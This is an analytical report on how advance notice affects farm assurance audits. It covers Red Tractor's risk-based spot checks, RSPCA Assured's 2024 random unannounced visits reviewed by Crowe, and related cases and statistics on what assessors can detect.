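# Announced and Unannounced Audits in Private Farm Assurance Schemes

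## How farm audits work and what advance notice changes

A farm assurance scheme is a private programme that sets standards for farms, checks whether farms meet them, and lets those that pass use a label or sell into a market. Britain's Red Tractor scheme covers crops, fresh produce, dairy, beef, lamb, pigs and poultry. RSPCA Assured, the animal charity RSPCA's farm assurance arm, certifies livestock and fish farms to higher welfare standards. Both schemes depend on audits, in which an assessor visits a farm, compares it with the scheme's standards and records each failure to meet one as a non-compliance. The farmer usually knows the date beforehand. How much this notice weakens the audit depends on what the farmer can change before the assessor arrives.

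Farm assurance schemes exist because buyers want proof that farms meet standards but do not want to collect it themselves. In *Purpose, scope and value of farm assurance* (2026), a joint statement by a farmers' union and a levy-funded agricultural board, NFU and AHDB argue that one independent audit can serve the whole supply chain, so supermarkets and processors do not need their own. They distinguish foundational schemes, which check legal requirements and accepted good practice, from enhanced schemes, which add standards such as organic production or higher welfare and may earn a premium. Public authorities also rely on these certificates. Official dairy hygiene inspectors visit assured farms every ten years and unassured farms every six months to two years, so a hygiene failing that the private audit misses may go undetected for years.

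### Who does what

The scheme owner controls the label and the rulebook. A certification body, a separate company that works under the international standard ISO 17065, makes the decisions on certificates. Four such companies employ the assessors who visit Red Tractor farms, according to Red Tractor's *About assessments*, and no assessor may carry out more than three routine audits in a row at one site. The farmer pays the fees and normally picks the certification body, but in dairy the first buyer of the milk picks it, under the membership rules of Red Tractor (2024).

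RSPCA Assured divides the work differently. The RSPCA writes the welfare standards, and a company called Supply Chain In-Sites acts as certification body and appoints an independent scheme manager, who rules on each audit report. The assessor who visits the farm acts for RSPCA Assured itself, so independent review begins only with the report. RSPCA Assured's *Membership agreement* also leaves the final decision on sanctions with the scheme. Farms pay an annual membership fee, and the last processor in the chain usually pays a levy on sales of labelled food.

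Much of the pressure to join comes from retailers, although they take no part in the visit. Many will buy only from assured farms, so a farmer who loses the certificate may lose them as customers.

### From booking to certificate

RSPCA Assured audits new members within 12 weeks of payment and existing members once a year. The scheme and the farmer agree on a time. The published guidance gives no standard notice period, but a farmer who cancels less than seven days before the audit may owe £199, which implies that most farmers know the date at least a week ahead.

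Farmers given notice also know what to prepare. In *Your RSPCA Assured assessment*, Winspear asks members to read the standards, find someone suitable to accompany the assessor, and have their veterinary health plans, medicine and treatment records, farm policies, training records and production records ready. On the day, the assessor shows identification, goes through disease precautions and explains the process. The farmer and assessor then walk the site together, looking at animals, buildings, equipment and records, and the assessor may talk to the stockpeople.

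RSPCA Assured's *Assessments* page for members says most visits take about two and a half hours. The scheme's page for shoppers, also titled *Assessments*, gives the average number of standards as 760, which leaves about 12 seconds for each. Many standards need only a glance, and large sites take longer, but an assessor with that many standards to check is sampling the farm and will tend to see what is in plain view.

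The assessor records failings in a report, which the farmer signs. The assessor may explain what evidence the scheme will accept, but may not advise on how to fix the failings. For an ordinary failing, a photo, an invoice or a vet's note can be enough, though a photo shows only a moment the farmer chose. Existing members have 28 days to send the evidence, and new members have 90. The certification body reviews the report and the evidence, then issues a certificate that lasts 12 months. For serious breaches, RSPCA Assured's *Reviews and sanctions* lists formal warnings, extra unannounced inspections at the farm's expense, and temporary or permanent withdrawal of membership.

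### What "unannounced" means

Farmers know the date of an announced visit days or weeks ahead. They get a few hours to about two days of warning before a short-notice visit, and learn of an unannounced visit only when the assessor arrives. Red Tractor uses the terms in nearly the same way. It gives up to 28 days' notice in most cases, less than 48 hours for short-notice visits, and none for unannounced ones. Under its *Risk-based approach to assessments*, it reserves unannounced visits mainly for farms that did badly at a routine audit.

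Other schemes are looser, including GLOBALG.A.P., an international scheme run from Cologne whose rules cover crops and fish farming. Under GLOBALG.A.P. (2025), an individual producer's renewal audit has a 10% chance each year of being "unannounced". Even then, the producer hears of it up to 48 hours ahead, may block out up to 15 dates beforehand, and may decline the first date for a good reason such as illness. The rule counts 48 hours as two working days, so a producer told on Friday morning could be audited on Tuesday morning. GLOBALG.A.P. kept this wording in its interim rules of September 2026.

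A claim that a scheme makes unannounced visits therefore tells a shopper little until someone supplies the number of hours.

### The case for giving notice

Schemes have practical reasons for making appointments. In *RSPCA Assured*, its 2024 review of the RSPCA scheme, the accountancy firm Crowe accepted that planned audits cover so many records that some notice is unavoidable. Medicine books and training files may be in a locked office, or with a manager who looks after several sites. If only a junior stockman is there, the assessor can look at the animals but has no one to ask about a rise in mortality. Some processes happen only on certain days, so an assessor who wants to watch one has to know when.

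Disease is a harder constraint. An assessor who visits two pig units in one day may carry infection from the first to the second. The National Pig Association has pointed out in the trade magazine Pig World that farms' biosecurity rules already limit how many visits a good assessor can make. A surprise visit is wasted if the buildings are empty, which can happen on poultry farms because they fill and clear their sheds in batches. In Crowe's review, 25 of the 225 surprise visits did not lead to a full assessment, mostly because the site held no RSPCA Assured stock that day.

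These are better reasons for giving the assessor information about the farm than for telling the farmer when the assessor will come. A scheme can collect stocking dates, phone numbers and disease rules from every member in advance without revealing the date of the visit. Red Tractor planned its spot checks this way, according to The Poultry Site's *New inspection regime to be rolled out to poultry sector* (2018): the assessor calls the numbers on file, waits for a minimum period, and leaves a failed-inspection card if nobody answers. By the summer of 2019 it had attempted more than 20 unannounced checks, and Red Tractor's *Pig Newsletter* (2019) reported that all but one were successful. RSPCA Assured requires members to have someone at the site within an hour of a request. Records can be submitted or reviewed separately, since Red Tractor members can upload them before the visit and GLOBALG.A.P.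 allows a desk review up to four weeks before an announced visit.

Public inspectors also favour giving little or no notice. Most official dairy hygiene inspections in England and Wales take place without an appointment, according to the Food Standards Agency's *Chapter 2.9 Dairy Hygiene Inspection*. In its agreement with Red Tractor on feed and food hygiene, the Food Standards Agency (2024) asks for audits to be unannounced "as far as possible". It accepts the standard reasons for giving notice, such as the assessor needing to see a particular process or needing staff present to produce records or livestock, but limits that notice to 24 hours if possible and 48 hours at most, compared with Red Tractor's usual maximum of 28 days.

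### Correction time

Whether it matters if a farmer gets two days' notice or 28 depends on the failing's correction time, which is how long it takes to put right. A farmer given more notice than that can fix the problem before the assessor arrives, but with less notice the assessor may see it.

Farm workers can fix some failings within hours, for example by scrubbing a dirty water trough, carrying in missing straw bales or removing a carcass from a pen. Records can change just as quickly, although schemes seldom treat them that way. *Practical Application of the Five Domains Animal Welfare Framework*, written by a welfare auditor with many years' experience, calls falsified records "very common" and advises supply-chain managers to rely mainly on what an auditor can see.

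Other problems take weeks to fix. Fresh shavings hide wet litter throughout a poultry shed for only a few days if the cause, such as leaking drinkers or poor ventilation, remains. Training staff properly means finding a trainer and freeing people from their work. In *Simplified Internal Audits of the Welfare Quality Protocol in Dairy Farms*, a study from Portugal (Ferreira, Stilwell and Stilwell, 2025), a vet visited seven dairy farms and told each what to improve, and a certification company audited them an average of 52 days later. Two farms with poor water provision added drinking points and improved their cleaning, and both got the top score for water at the audit. Four improved their methods of disbudding, the removal of calves' horn buds. The farm with only nine days between visits managed neither change and was the only one to fail.

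Lameness and skin injuries showed no consistent improvement across the seven farms. A farmer cannot fix these problems, or a lack of space, before a visit. *Treatment protocols for claw horn lesions and their impact on lameness recovery* gives an idea of how quickly cows recover from lameness. Researchers treated 70 moderately lame young cows in one herd and checked them 28 days later. Fifteen of the 20 cows given a hoof trim, a painkiller and a block to take weight off the bad claw had recovered, compared with 6 of the 15 given only the trim. These were easy cases, with a lesion on one foot and no history of lameness.

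Chickens' feet can also show what conditions were like in the past. In *Impact of Trace Minerals on Wound Healing of Footpad Dermatitis in Broilers*, 71% of the birds had foot lesions at 21 days old. The researchers spread fresh, dry litter that day and twice more, and were still scoring lesions three weeks later.

The American dairy industry's scheme sorts failings in a similar order. The National Dairy FARM Program's *FARM Animal Care Version 5* requires an immediate end to routine tail docking. It allows up to nine months to fix gaps in staff training or access to water, and up to three years to correct high rates of lameness or injured hocks (the joint halfway up the hind leg). An industry body chose these deadlines, so they reflect how long it is willing to wait as much as how long healing takes, though they do recognise that lameness across a herd can't be fixed quickly.

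Take an invented dairy farm with 200 cows, whose owner hears on a Monday that the assessor will come the following Monday.

| Failing on the day of the call | What seven days allow | What the assessor finds |
|---|---|---|
| Dirty troughs, a dead calf in a pen | An hour or two of work | Nothing |
| Medicine records three weeks behind | An evening of writing, partly from memory | A complete book |
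| New worker without training | A briefing and a signed sheet | Papers in order; questions to the worker may expose the gap |
| Disbudding without pain relief | A new written protocol | A protocol with no history of use |
| Too few drinking points | New pipework, if a plumber is free | Probably the failing |
| 180 stalls for 200 cows | No time to build | The failing, unless 20 cows have left |
| 50 lame cows | A visit from the hoof trimmer | Most of the 50, still lame |
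| Swollen hocks | Deeper bedding | The swellings |

Even at the hoof trial's recovery rates, between 12 and 30 of the 50 lame cows would still be lame after four weeks. However, the row on stalls points to a weakness in the idea, because correction time depends on the quickest way to make a failing disappear, which may not be the proper remedy. Building stalls takes months, but a farm can send 20 cows, including the lamest, to another site in an afternoon.

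Cutting the notice from seven days to 48 hours changes little here. The farmer still has time to clean the troughs and fill in the book, but has less time for training and plumbing. To see the dead calf, the assessor has to arrive without warning, and even an hour's wait at the gate may give the farmer enough time to remove it.

An audit report may omit a problem that was present during the visit. *Use of welfare outcome information in three types of dairy farm inspection* compared audit reports from organic dairy farms with published research and found lower rates of welfare problems in the reports. The audited farms may have had fewer problems, but the authors also suggest that assessors grow less sensitive to problems or leave them out to avoid a confrontation with the farmer. Making the audit unannounced does not prevent either kind of omission.

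### Detection and deterrence

The discussion so far has been about detection, meaning what an assessor sees on the day of the audit. Surprise audits may also have a deterrent effect, meaning they change how the farm runs on days when no assessor comes, and either effect can occur without the other.

Suppose a farm's troughs are dirty one day in five. An audit with a week's notice will almost never find them dirty. One unannounced visit has a 20% chance of doing so, and three on separate, randomly chosen days have a chance of 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. If only one annual audit in ten is unannounced, the chance in any given year falls to 2%. An occasional unannounced visit is therefore a poor way to detect intermittent failings, though better than an announced one.

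Deterrence depends on what the farmer stands to lose. In purely financial terms, keeping troughs clean every day is worthwhile if it costs less than the yearly chance of getting caught multiplied by the resulting loss. A 2% chance of losing £50,000 justifies spending up to £1,000 a year. If the farmer only has to provide a photograph of a clean trough within 28 days, almost no spending is justified. Unannounced audits with mild penalties may therefore find failings but prevent few of them.

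Schemes expect unannounced visits to prevent some lapses in standards. In Pig World, Red Tractor advised producers to keep paperwork up to date "at all times" because a spot check could cover any of the standards. Crowe expected a wider programme of unannounced visits to help maintain standards throughout the year. Neither prediction comes with a measurement of what farms do between visits.

Advance notice also affects the rest of the year, partly for the better. An audit date prompts farmers to do overdue jobs. Farmers Weekly's *Top tips to pass a pig farm assurance scheme audit* starts its list with updating the veterinary health plan, which benefits pigs no matter who reads it. A drinking point that a farmer installs for the assessor still supplies water afterwards. Other improvements are staged and lapse once the assessor leaves, and Ferreira and colleagues warn that farms may keep up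 their improvements only until the certification audit.

Deterrence also complicates any comparison between the two kinds of visit. If farmers keep to the standards because an assessor could turn up on any day, surprise visits will find few failings. The first surprise visits to farms that have only ever had appointments measure almost only detection, because deterrence has had little chance to take effect. A low count of failings can mean that farms were honest all along, that the threat of surprise visits had already improved them, or that assessors were checking things no farmer could have changed in time for an announced visit.

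## Red Tractor: surprise visits for farms with poor records

Red Tractor began unannounced spot checks on pig farms after its chief executive appeared before a committee of MPs in October 2017 over a scandal at a chicken factory. Red Tractor's assessors had not audited the factory, and the failings there concerned food labels, not animals. But the MPs' complaint that businesses could prepare for their audits applied equally to farms.

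### The 2 Sisters inquiry

The factory was a cutting plant in West Bromwich owned by 2 Sisters, one of Britain's largest chicken processors. An undercover reporter for The Guardian and ITV had worked 12 shifts there, and the film showed a worker changing a label. MPs feared that the plant was passing off older meat as fresher. Red Tractor suspended the plant on 3 October 2017 and reinstated it six days later, after carrying out its own inspection.

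The plant's certificate came under BRC Global Standards, a separate food safety scheme for factories. Red Tractor had its own standard for meat plants, but to spare factories a second audit it accepted BRC's as equivalent. BRC's technical director, David Brackston, told the Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee that he believed none of the audits at this plant had been unannounced (hearing transcript, *2 Sisters and Standards in Poultry Processing*, 2017). BRC let each factory or its customers choose between announced and unannounced audits, and added a plus sign to the grade of those that chose unannounced ones. About eight other 2 Sisters plants had done so.

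BRC's audits lasted two to three days, and auditors were supposed to spend half of that time on the factory floor. They also picked a product at random, usually one to four months old, and traced it through the plant's records. A factory could tidy its floor before an announced visit but had no say in which batch the auditor would trace. Even so, Brackston admitted that during an audit "people will tend to be on their best behaviour".

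In BRC's unannounced audits, the auditor had to sign in, put on protective clothing and reach the production floor within 30 minutes of arriving. The MP Caroline Johnson objected that staff could change things in that time. A worker can stop switching labels in seconds, so a surprise audit might have missed the switching too. The Grocer later described the half hour as a warning that Red Tractor gave, but according to the transcript it was BRC's rule, and the half hour began when the auditor arrived.

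In its November 2017 report, the committee told assurance schemes to treat the scandal as a "wake-up call" and condemned suppliers' freedom to opt out of unannounced inspections. The Grocer used the headline "Easy to game" for its story on the MPs' verdict.

Red Tractor's chief executive, Jim Moseley, told the hearing that the scheme already rated farms and meat plants by risk, and that riskier sites would get more unannounced audits. New rules for pig farms followed.

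### Rosebury Farm and the promise of more visits

Under the new rules, a pig farm that did badly at its routine audit would get a second, shorter audit without notice, which Red Tractor calls a spot check. Assessors made the first spot checks three months after the rules began, according to Pig World.

In 2018, The Times and the vegan campaign group Animal Equality obtained covert footage from Rosebury Farm, a Red Tractor pig farm in Bedfordshire. According to The Grocer, the film showed a worker swinging piglets against a wall by their legs, and workers using an electric prod to drive pigs onto lorries. Dozens of dead piglets lay on the floor of the farrowing sheds, where sows give birth, with live ones trapped beside them. Larger pigs were crowded on top of one another. Red Tractor's auditors had inspected and approved the farm in July, during the three months of filming.

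Red Tractor expelled the farm. Assessors who went there unannounced after the footage came to light found several further breaches.

Because the dates overlap, Rosebury allows an unusually direct comparison between an audit and ordinary days on the same farm. The comparison does not prove the farmer staged the audit. A worker who hits piglets will probably stop when a visitor walks in, announced or not, and staff can clear dead piglets from a shed within an hour or so. Crowding is harder to hide, and if the pens were as full in July as in the film, the assessor either overlooked it or thought it acceptable. The campaign group also chose which parts of its three months of film to publish. The breaches assessors found themselves are firmer evidence, although they knew about the film by then and may have looked harder than usual.

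Rosebury passed its audit in July, so it would probably not have had a spot check under rules that choose farms by their audit results.

The Times also reported that only 50 of Red Tractor's 60,000 inspections a year were unannounced, or one in 1,200. Red Tractor answered that its scheme compared "extremely favourably" with others around the world.

In September 2018 Moseley promised more surprise visits. Poultry News reported that farms that failed the standards would face more frequent and unannounced inspections from November, with "full roll-out across all farms in 2019". Red Tractor announced this alongside a £1.5 million television campaign for its logo. Moseley said the tougher regime had been in development for 12 months, so work on it began before anyone filmed at Rosebury.

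The regime was extended to poultry farms in April 2019, according to The Poultry Site, and by March 2023 it also covered dairy. It still does not cover beef and lamb, crops or fresh produce, so "all farms" has so far meant farms in three of Red Tractor's six sectors.

Red Tractor does not appear to publish a yearly count of unannounced visits. Its *Most pig farms unaffected by new inspection approach* (2019) gives the most detailed figures. It reported more than 1,400 pig audits and more than 20 spot checks by July 2019, or roughly one spot check for every 70 audits, and said that 90% of members had seen no change to their inspections. If the remaining 10% is a share of those 1,400 audits, about 140 farms faced some change, and most must have been waiting for a spot check or had only been moved to shorter notice.

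The same newsletter describes these as nine months of results, which would put the start in autumn 2018 and the first spot checks in February 2019. That fits the November start Moseley had announced, although The Poultry Site reported in December 2018 that the pig sector had adopted the regime the year before.

### The present rules

Rule 40 of the Red Tractor (2024) membership rules allows the scheme, the certification body and anyone they authorise to visit any member without notice. Rule 43 lets them order extra visits, announced or unannounced, at the farmer's expense.

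Red Tractor has a set procedure for using these powers only for pigs, dairy and poultry. It begins with the routine audit, which normally happens once a year for pigs and poultry and every 18 months for dairy. Red Tractor then scores the farm based on the number of non-compliances the assessor recorded and the weight the scheme gives each standard. The weights reflect the damage a breach could do to the scheme's reputation. Rough handling of livestock counts for more than a missing farm map, and poor records of animal movements count for more than a missing complaints record. Assessors also label non-compliances "minor" or "major", but those labels do not affect the score.

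Red Tractor set out the next steps in its March 2023 rules, and its web page on risk-based assessments gives the same sequence.

| Result | What the farmer must do | Effect on the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Routine audit: few or lightly weighted non-compliances | Correct them within 28 days | None, if the farmer meets the deadline |
| Routine audit: many or heavily weighted non-compliances | Correct them, pay for a spot check and return a questionnaire, all within 28 days | None yet, if the farmer meets the deadline |
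| First spot check: improvement | Nothing beyond correcting any new failings | None; the next routine audit may come at shorter notice |
| First spot check: still poor | Correct the failings, pay for a second spot check and return a new questionnaire | Suspension; the farm cannot sell its animals or milk as assured |
| Second spot check: still poor | Apply again as a new member to return | Removal from the scheme |

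The questionnaire asks for milking times, weaning, vet visits, market days, any period when the site will be empty, and the phone numbers of at least three people. If the assessor has waited at least an hour and still cannot start, the farmer must pay for another attempt.

A farmer in this procedure therefore knows that a spot check is coming and has already paid for it, but does not know the date. This still makes it harder to tidy up just for the visit, because the farmer has to keep the farm in order for weeks instead of one morning, which comes close to actually meeting the standards. But the rules set no deadline for the visit, and a farm that passes goes back to audits by appointment.

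The certification body can suspend a farm without a spot check if the farmer refuses or unreasonably delays a visit, or if the assessor records an excessive number of non-compliances or finds the same one at successive audits. It can also suspend a farm on evidence from a third party that it reasonably believes to be reliable. A suspended farm that has not corrected the problems within three months can lose its certificate.

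The rule on outside evidence covers covert footage. In a statement on upholding its standards, Red Tractor (2025) said it would review any footage or allegations, consult vets if needed and make a spot check "where necessary". It might then require more unannounced visits or cameras on the farm. How soon a suspension would follow is unclear, because one part of the statement allows suspension during an investigation into serious mistreatment, while another limits it to cases where the scheme has confirmed a clear breach.

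Footage can lead to an unannounced visit to a farm with a good audit record, as it did at Rosebury. The Grocer reported that RSPCA Assured's surprise visits in 2024, of which there were about 200, also followed exposés. But such visits happen only if a whistleblower or an activist has already been inside the farm and seen what was wrong.

### Pig producers' objections

Pig producers raised several complaints at a National Pig Association meeting a month after the first spot checks, and Pig World put the main ones to Red Tractor.

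One complaint was that Red Tractor kept the weights secret. The scheme replied that assessors did not know them either, which kept them impartial. This is plausible, since an assessor who knew that one more non-compliance would trigger a spot check might be tempted to leave it out. Secrecy also makes it harder for farmers to work out which failings to hide first, though Red Tractor did not give that as a reason. But it puts farmers who want to dispute a score at a disadvantage, because they cannot see how Red Tractor reached it and have to appeal to Red Tractor itself.

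Producers also asked why they could not lower their score by fixing simple failings on the day, or within the usual 28 days. Red Tractor refused because it wanted farms to have no failings when the assessor arrived, and not to wait for an audit to point them out. This rule is sensible because the score is supposed to reflect conditions on an ordinary day, such as whether the pigs had water that morning, rather than whether the farmer can quickly fix a trough.

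Red Tractor conceded less than producers wanted on chance events, such as something breaking just before an audit. It pointed out that some standards, such as those on the width of floor slats, already allowed a margin, and said it would consider adding more. An unlucky result does limited harm because a sound farm should pass its spot check, but the farmer still has to pay for the check.

Simple arithmetic gives some support to the complaint about bias against large farms. If each site has a 10% chance of a serious failing on audit day, a farm with three sites has a 27% chance of at least one. In its July 2019 newsletter, Red Tractor told producers that it added up the non-compliances from all sites under one membership, and that a spot check would cover every site. A large business may well deserve more scrutiny because it keeps more pigs, but a score that does not allow for size will also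 pick out large farms that are no worse run than small ones. Red Tractor said it would soon commission an analysis of farm size.

Producers also worried that missing paperwork could count for more than the condition of their pigs. Red Tractor said practical standards generally carried more weight, but it defended strict checks on antibiotic records and on lists of staff competent to do jobs such as tail docking.

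Red Tractor also assured producers that an unannounced inspection "does not mean it's a bad farm". Its rules make that hard to believe, since a farm that scores poorly gets a spot check and has to pay for it. Tying surprise visits to poor results may also make them harder to extend to other farms, because any farmer who received one would feel accused.

### Farms that do well by appointment

Red Tractor selects farms for surprise visits based on their results at announced ones. A farmer who makes the farm look compliant for the routine audit gets a good score and avoids a spot check.

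The failings that most often led to spot checks on pig farms suggest that audit results depend heavily on preparation. Red Tractor listed seven: delays in putting down pigs that needed it, incomplete health plans, poor access to water, sick or injured pigs without prompt care, unsafe housing, badly stored carcasses, and floor slats outside the legal widths. Worn slats can take a while to replace, but a farmer with up to 28 days' notice could correct most of the other failings before the assessor came. The newsletter advised going through the health plan with the vet before the audit. A farm that still fails on such points has either not prepared or cannot cope even with warning. It deserves a second visit, but this way of choosing farms may miss worse ones whose managers are better organised.

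There is a strong argument for targeting, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 pig farms have serious failings on ordinary days, and 60 of them hide those failings from announced audits. The other 40 score badly, as do 45 sound farms that had a bad day. Red Tractor then spot-checks all 85. Those visits reach 40 of the 100 bad farms, while 85 visits to farms chosen at random would reach only eight or nine.

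However, the targeted visits miss all 60 farms that stage their audits, and will keep missing them as long as those farms pass. Under random selection, each of the 60 would have an 8.5% chance of a surprise visit each year, or about a 59% chance of at least one over ten years. Combining the two methods would give up some efficiency so that these farms could also be visited. If Red Tractor kept 60 visits for farms with poor scores and spread 25 at random across all 1,000, every farm would have at least a 2.5% chance each year. Different assumptions would change most of these figures, but purely targeted visits would still miss every farm that hides its failings well enough to pass.

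The rules affect what farmers do, as well as which farms assessors visit. Red Tractor's motto for the regime is "every member, every standard, every day", yet it told producers in Pig World that the best way to avoid an unannounced audit was to comply with every standard "at your next routine inspection". Farmers who meet the standards all year would pass that inspection easily, so the threat of a spot check mainly gives the others a reason to prepare better for it.

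### The Farm Assurance Review

Campaigners and MPs wanted more surprise inspections, but many farmers wanted fewer audits of any kind. Farming unions and the levy board AHDB set up the UK Farm Assurance Review after a row over Red Tractor's Greener Farms Commitment, a proposed set of environmental standards. The review, published on 20 January 2025, called for a "fundamental reset" (Farmers Guide, *It should be better than this*, 2025). Its lead commissioner, David Llewellyn, said many farmers felt permanently in jeopardy because "make or break" audits decided whether they could stay in business (Brayford, *Farm assurance 'reset' required to rebuild farmers' confidence*).

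The first of the review's nine main recommendations was to reduce and simplify audits and carry them out more consistently. A more detailed recommendation was that schemes should base the timing and content of visits on a farm's earlier results. As Red Tractor (2025) summarised it in its response, schemes should also tell each farm its risk assessment, and certification bodies should continue to contact farmers before an audit to explain the process and take questions.

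Contacting the farmer before every audit is hard to reconcile with unannounced visits. A certification body could avoid this conflict by explaining the process once a year without giving a date, but a call a few days before each visit would give the farmer notice. Under the Food Standards Agency's agreement with Red Tractor, however, feed and food hygiene audits should be unannounced as far as possible.

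Red Tractor supported the recommendation on risk. It said it already had a risk-based approach for pigs, poultry and dairy, but had not yet developed one that gave credit to low-risk farms. If it gives that credit on the basis of announced audits alone, it will make the weakness in its spot checks worse. At present, a farm that successfully conceals its usual conditions at announced audits avoids surprise visits but still has a routine audit every year or 18 months. If good results also earned longer gaps between audits, assessors would visit such a farm less often, and a pig farm that moved from yearly audits to one every two years would have half as many to prepare for.

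Longer gaps between audits are still some way off. In a March 2026 progress report, Red Tractor (2026) said it would try out risk-based audits on pig farms first. It agreed with longer gaps in principle but said certification bodies, retailers and UKAS, the national body that accredits certifiers, would have to consent. Red Tractor's *Pigs Scheme* places the move to a "more risk-based assessment delivery model" between 2027 and 2030. The plan also includes "farm profiling" and measures of the animals' welfare, and possibly live monitoring later. Ratings based on a year of such information would be harder for farms to manipulate than ratings based on one visit, so the choice of evidence may matter more than the length of the gap.

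Llewellyn's final monitoring report, in May 2026, found schemes at different stages of adopting the review. Meat Management quoted him as welcoming the progress reported in Red Tractor's action plan. *Pigs Sector Board Update* (Houston, 2026), an account for members of the board's June meeting, describes work on the wording of standards, stocking density and pens for sows, but does not mention unannounced visits.

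So far the review has led mainly to proposals for a shorter rulebook. In September 2026 Red Tractor proposed cutting its beef and lamb requirements by a third and its dairy requirements by a quarter (FarmingUK, *Red Tractor proposes one-third cut to Beef & Lamb requirements*, 2026). These changes would merge some requirements and drop unnecessary detail, and would not take effect before 2027. Tim Lock, who chairs the dairy board, said that in most cases farmers would have to meet the same expectations but would find it easier to prepare for assessments. In November Red Tractor also proposed removing about a quarter of its crop standards and audit points (FarmingUK, *Arable farmers could see quarter of Red Tractor requirements scrapped*, 2026).

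Easier preparation helps both honest farmers and those who stage their audits. A shorter rulebook would help unannounced visits more, because an assessor could check a larger share of the rules in a brief visit and would need fewer documents from the farm office. Since February 2026, farmers have also been able to add live, location-stamped photos to the records they upload to Red Tractor's optional online portal.

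Red Tractor is also reviewing how often assessors visit and what they check. It could use that review to add some random spot checks, but so far it has proposed changes only to the standards, not to how farms are selected for surprise visits.

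## RSPCA Assured: the 2024 footage and 200 unannounced visits

In the summer of 2024 the RSPCA commissioned unannounced visits to 225 randomly chosen RSPCA Assured sites, including farms that had always done well in announced audits. Red Tractor's rules do not provide for such visits. The RSPCA acted under pressure after the campaign group Animal Rising released footage from farms in the scheme. The accountancy firm Crowe oversaw the visits and concluded that they found much the same failings as ordinary audits. If Crowe is right, advance notice makes less difference to what audits find than campaigners believe, at least on these farms.

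### What Animal Rising filmed

Animal Rising's investigators made 60 visits to 45 UK farms over four months, filming and photographing pigs, laying hens, meat chickens, salmon and trout. In June 2024 the group reported that it had found animals suffering on every farm. Ayesha Smart, a barrister who specialises in animal welfare law, reviewed the material and counted 280 breaches of legal standards and 94 of official codes of practice, according to *Ayesha Smart* (2024), a notice from her chambers, 33 Bedford Row. Her count is an opinion given for the campaign's own report and does not have the standing of a court's findings.

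Some scenes showed neglect. Plant Based News' *Chris Packham Calls On RSPCA To Suspend ‘Assured’ Welfare Label* describes pigs dying of infections in Somerset, salmon with missing eyes at a Scottish site, and live chicks in Norfolk pecking at dead ones on the shed floor. Other scenes showed ordinary practice. Nine of the 12 pig farms had pigs with docked tails, although docking is supposed to be a last resort against tail biting. Workers grabbed hens by the legs, which the scheme's standards allow if they hold both legs. An assessor could see a docked tail on any day, so advance notice was not the reason the scheme overlooked unjustified docking, if it did.

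Neither the article nor the notice from Smart's chambers explains how Animal Rising chose its farms. They were not a random sample of members, since eight of the 45 did not belong to the scheme. Animal Rising also wants the scheme closed, so it had good reason to choose farms where it expected the worst conditions. The film is therefore evidence that such conditions exist on certified farms, but much weaker evidence of how common they are.

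### What the scheme found on the same farms

RSPCA Assured replied that welfare breaches were "very rare", The Grocer reported that June. In 2023, under 1% of members (23) had committed breaches serious enough for suspension or removal, and 89% had met every standard or missed fewer than five. A spokesperson added that a breach could be as small as incorrect paperwork or a broken fence.

The 1% figure counts only members whom the scheme caught and punished. It would exclude a farmer who hid serious failings from every audit, so it is not evidence against the charge that audits miss such failings. The 89% figure also means that 11% of members had five breaches or more. RSPCA Assured had 3,959 members at the end of 2023, so 11% is more than 400 businesses.

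The scheme then sent assessors to the filmed farms. The RSPCA puts the total at 40, made up of the 37 members on Animal Rising's list and three more that the campaigners had misidentified. Assessors recorded 90 non-compliances on 22 of these farms and none on the other 18. RSPCA Assured expelled three members and sanctioned nine, with measures ranging from advice to unannounced visits. The RSPCA said most of the allegations "were not evident on investigation".

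This was to be expected for many of the allegations, because a farmer can remove a dead chick in seconds and some of the footage was months old. The RSPCA does not say whether assessors gave notice of these visits, but after the national headlines any farmer could expect one without notice. The scheme asks people to report suffering at once, and it can fairly complain that campaigners make suffering harder to verify when they hold footage back for a joint release.

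Smart's count comes to about eight alleged breaches per farm, and the scheme's to just over two. Part of the gap must come from method, since Smart compared pictures with the law and official codes, while the assessors visited on a different day and compared the farms with the RSPCA's standards.

The penalties are more informative than either count. In 2023 the scheme suspended or expelled about 0.6% of its members. At that rate, it would penalise about one farm in a group of 40 every four years, but here it expelled three. Animal Rising may have picked unusually bad farms, the publicity may have made the scheme stricter, and ordinary audits may have been missing farms that deserved expulsion. Only visits to farms not chosen for their faults could show how much each explanation contributes.

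### Crowe's visits

Crowe drew its 225 sites at random, in proportion to the species that members keep, and assessors completed full assessments at 200 of them. The assessments focused on the "Five Domains", a framework that covers an animal's nutrition, surroundings, health, behaviour and mental state. For half of the visits, either a specialist audit company working for Crowe did the assessment or a member of Crowe's team accompanied an RSPCA Assured assessor. The scheme's own assessors did the other half without an outsider present. RSPCA Assured's *Trustees’ Report and Accounts* (2024) omits this detail and states that Crowe "visited and assessed 200 farms".

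The assessors recorded 294 non-compliances, or about 1.5 per farm. Half the farms had none, and 93% had fewer than five. A laying hen farm with 14 and a salmon farm with 16 together accounted for a tenth of the total. Salmon farms had the highest average, at six, which Crowe attributed mainly to two sites with missing welfare data and paperwork that assessors could not verify. Most non-compliances across all species were minor or administrative.

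Crowe found these results consistent with those of planned audits. It concluded that the existing system was detecting non-compliances and that the scheme was "operating effectively".

The conclusion deserves considerable weight. Crowe's farms were selected at random, whereas Animal Rising chose the farms in its film. Assessors identified no failings at half of Crowe's farms on unannounced visits, which would be very unlikely if most members staged their audits. If a quarter of members regularly hid four failings each, surprise visits would find an average of 1.5 failings per farm instead of the 0.5 found on planned visits, and that difference would be hard to miss. Crowe also reported that nobody had been sure beforehand how the results would compare.

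The outside auditors recorded about as many non-compliances as RSPCA Assured's own staff. This is some evidence against the suspicion that the scheme's assessors are lenient with its members, although they may have been more careful than usual during a review of their own work.

Even a witness for the campaign gives some reason to expect Crowe's result. Alice Brough, a former pig vet who contributed to Animal Rising's report, said she had seen many instances of suffering at pre-arranged RSPCA inspections. If suffering is visible even when the farmer has had time to prepare, removing the notice may not add much to what assessors see, and the problem would be what they are willing to accept.

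With a sample of 200 and failings so unevenly spread, the true average for all members could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 1.8 failings per farm, by a rough calculation. The review could have revealed widespread staging, but it could easily have missed a difference of a fifth between planned and unannounced visits.

### Equal totals from a shorter list

Assessors checked fewer standards on the surprise visits. Crowe said that the average rulebook contains more than 500 standards and that its assessors left some out, such as those that required a full set of administrative records. Crowe did not publish how many were left out.

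The number of standards checked affects the comparison between planned audits and surprise visits. If planned audits each covered 500 standards and found 1.5 failings on average, the rate would be three per 1,000 checks. If surprise visits covered only 300 standards and found the same average, the rate would be five per 1,000, or two-thirds higher.

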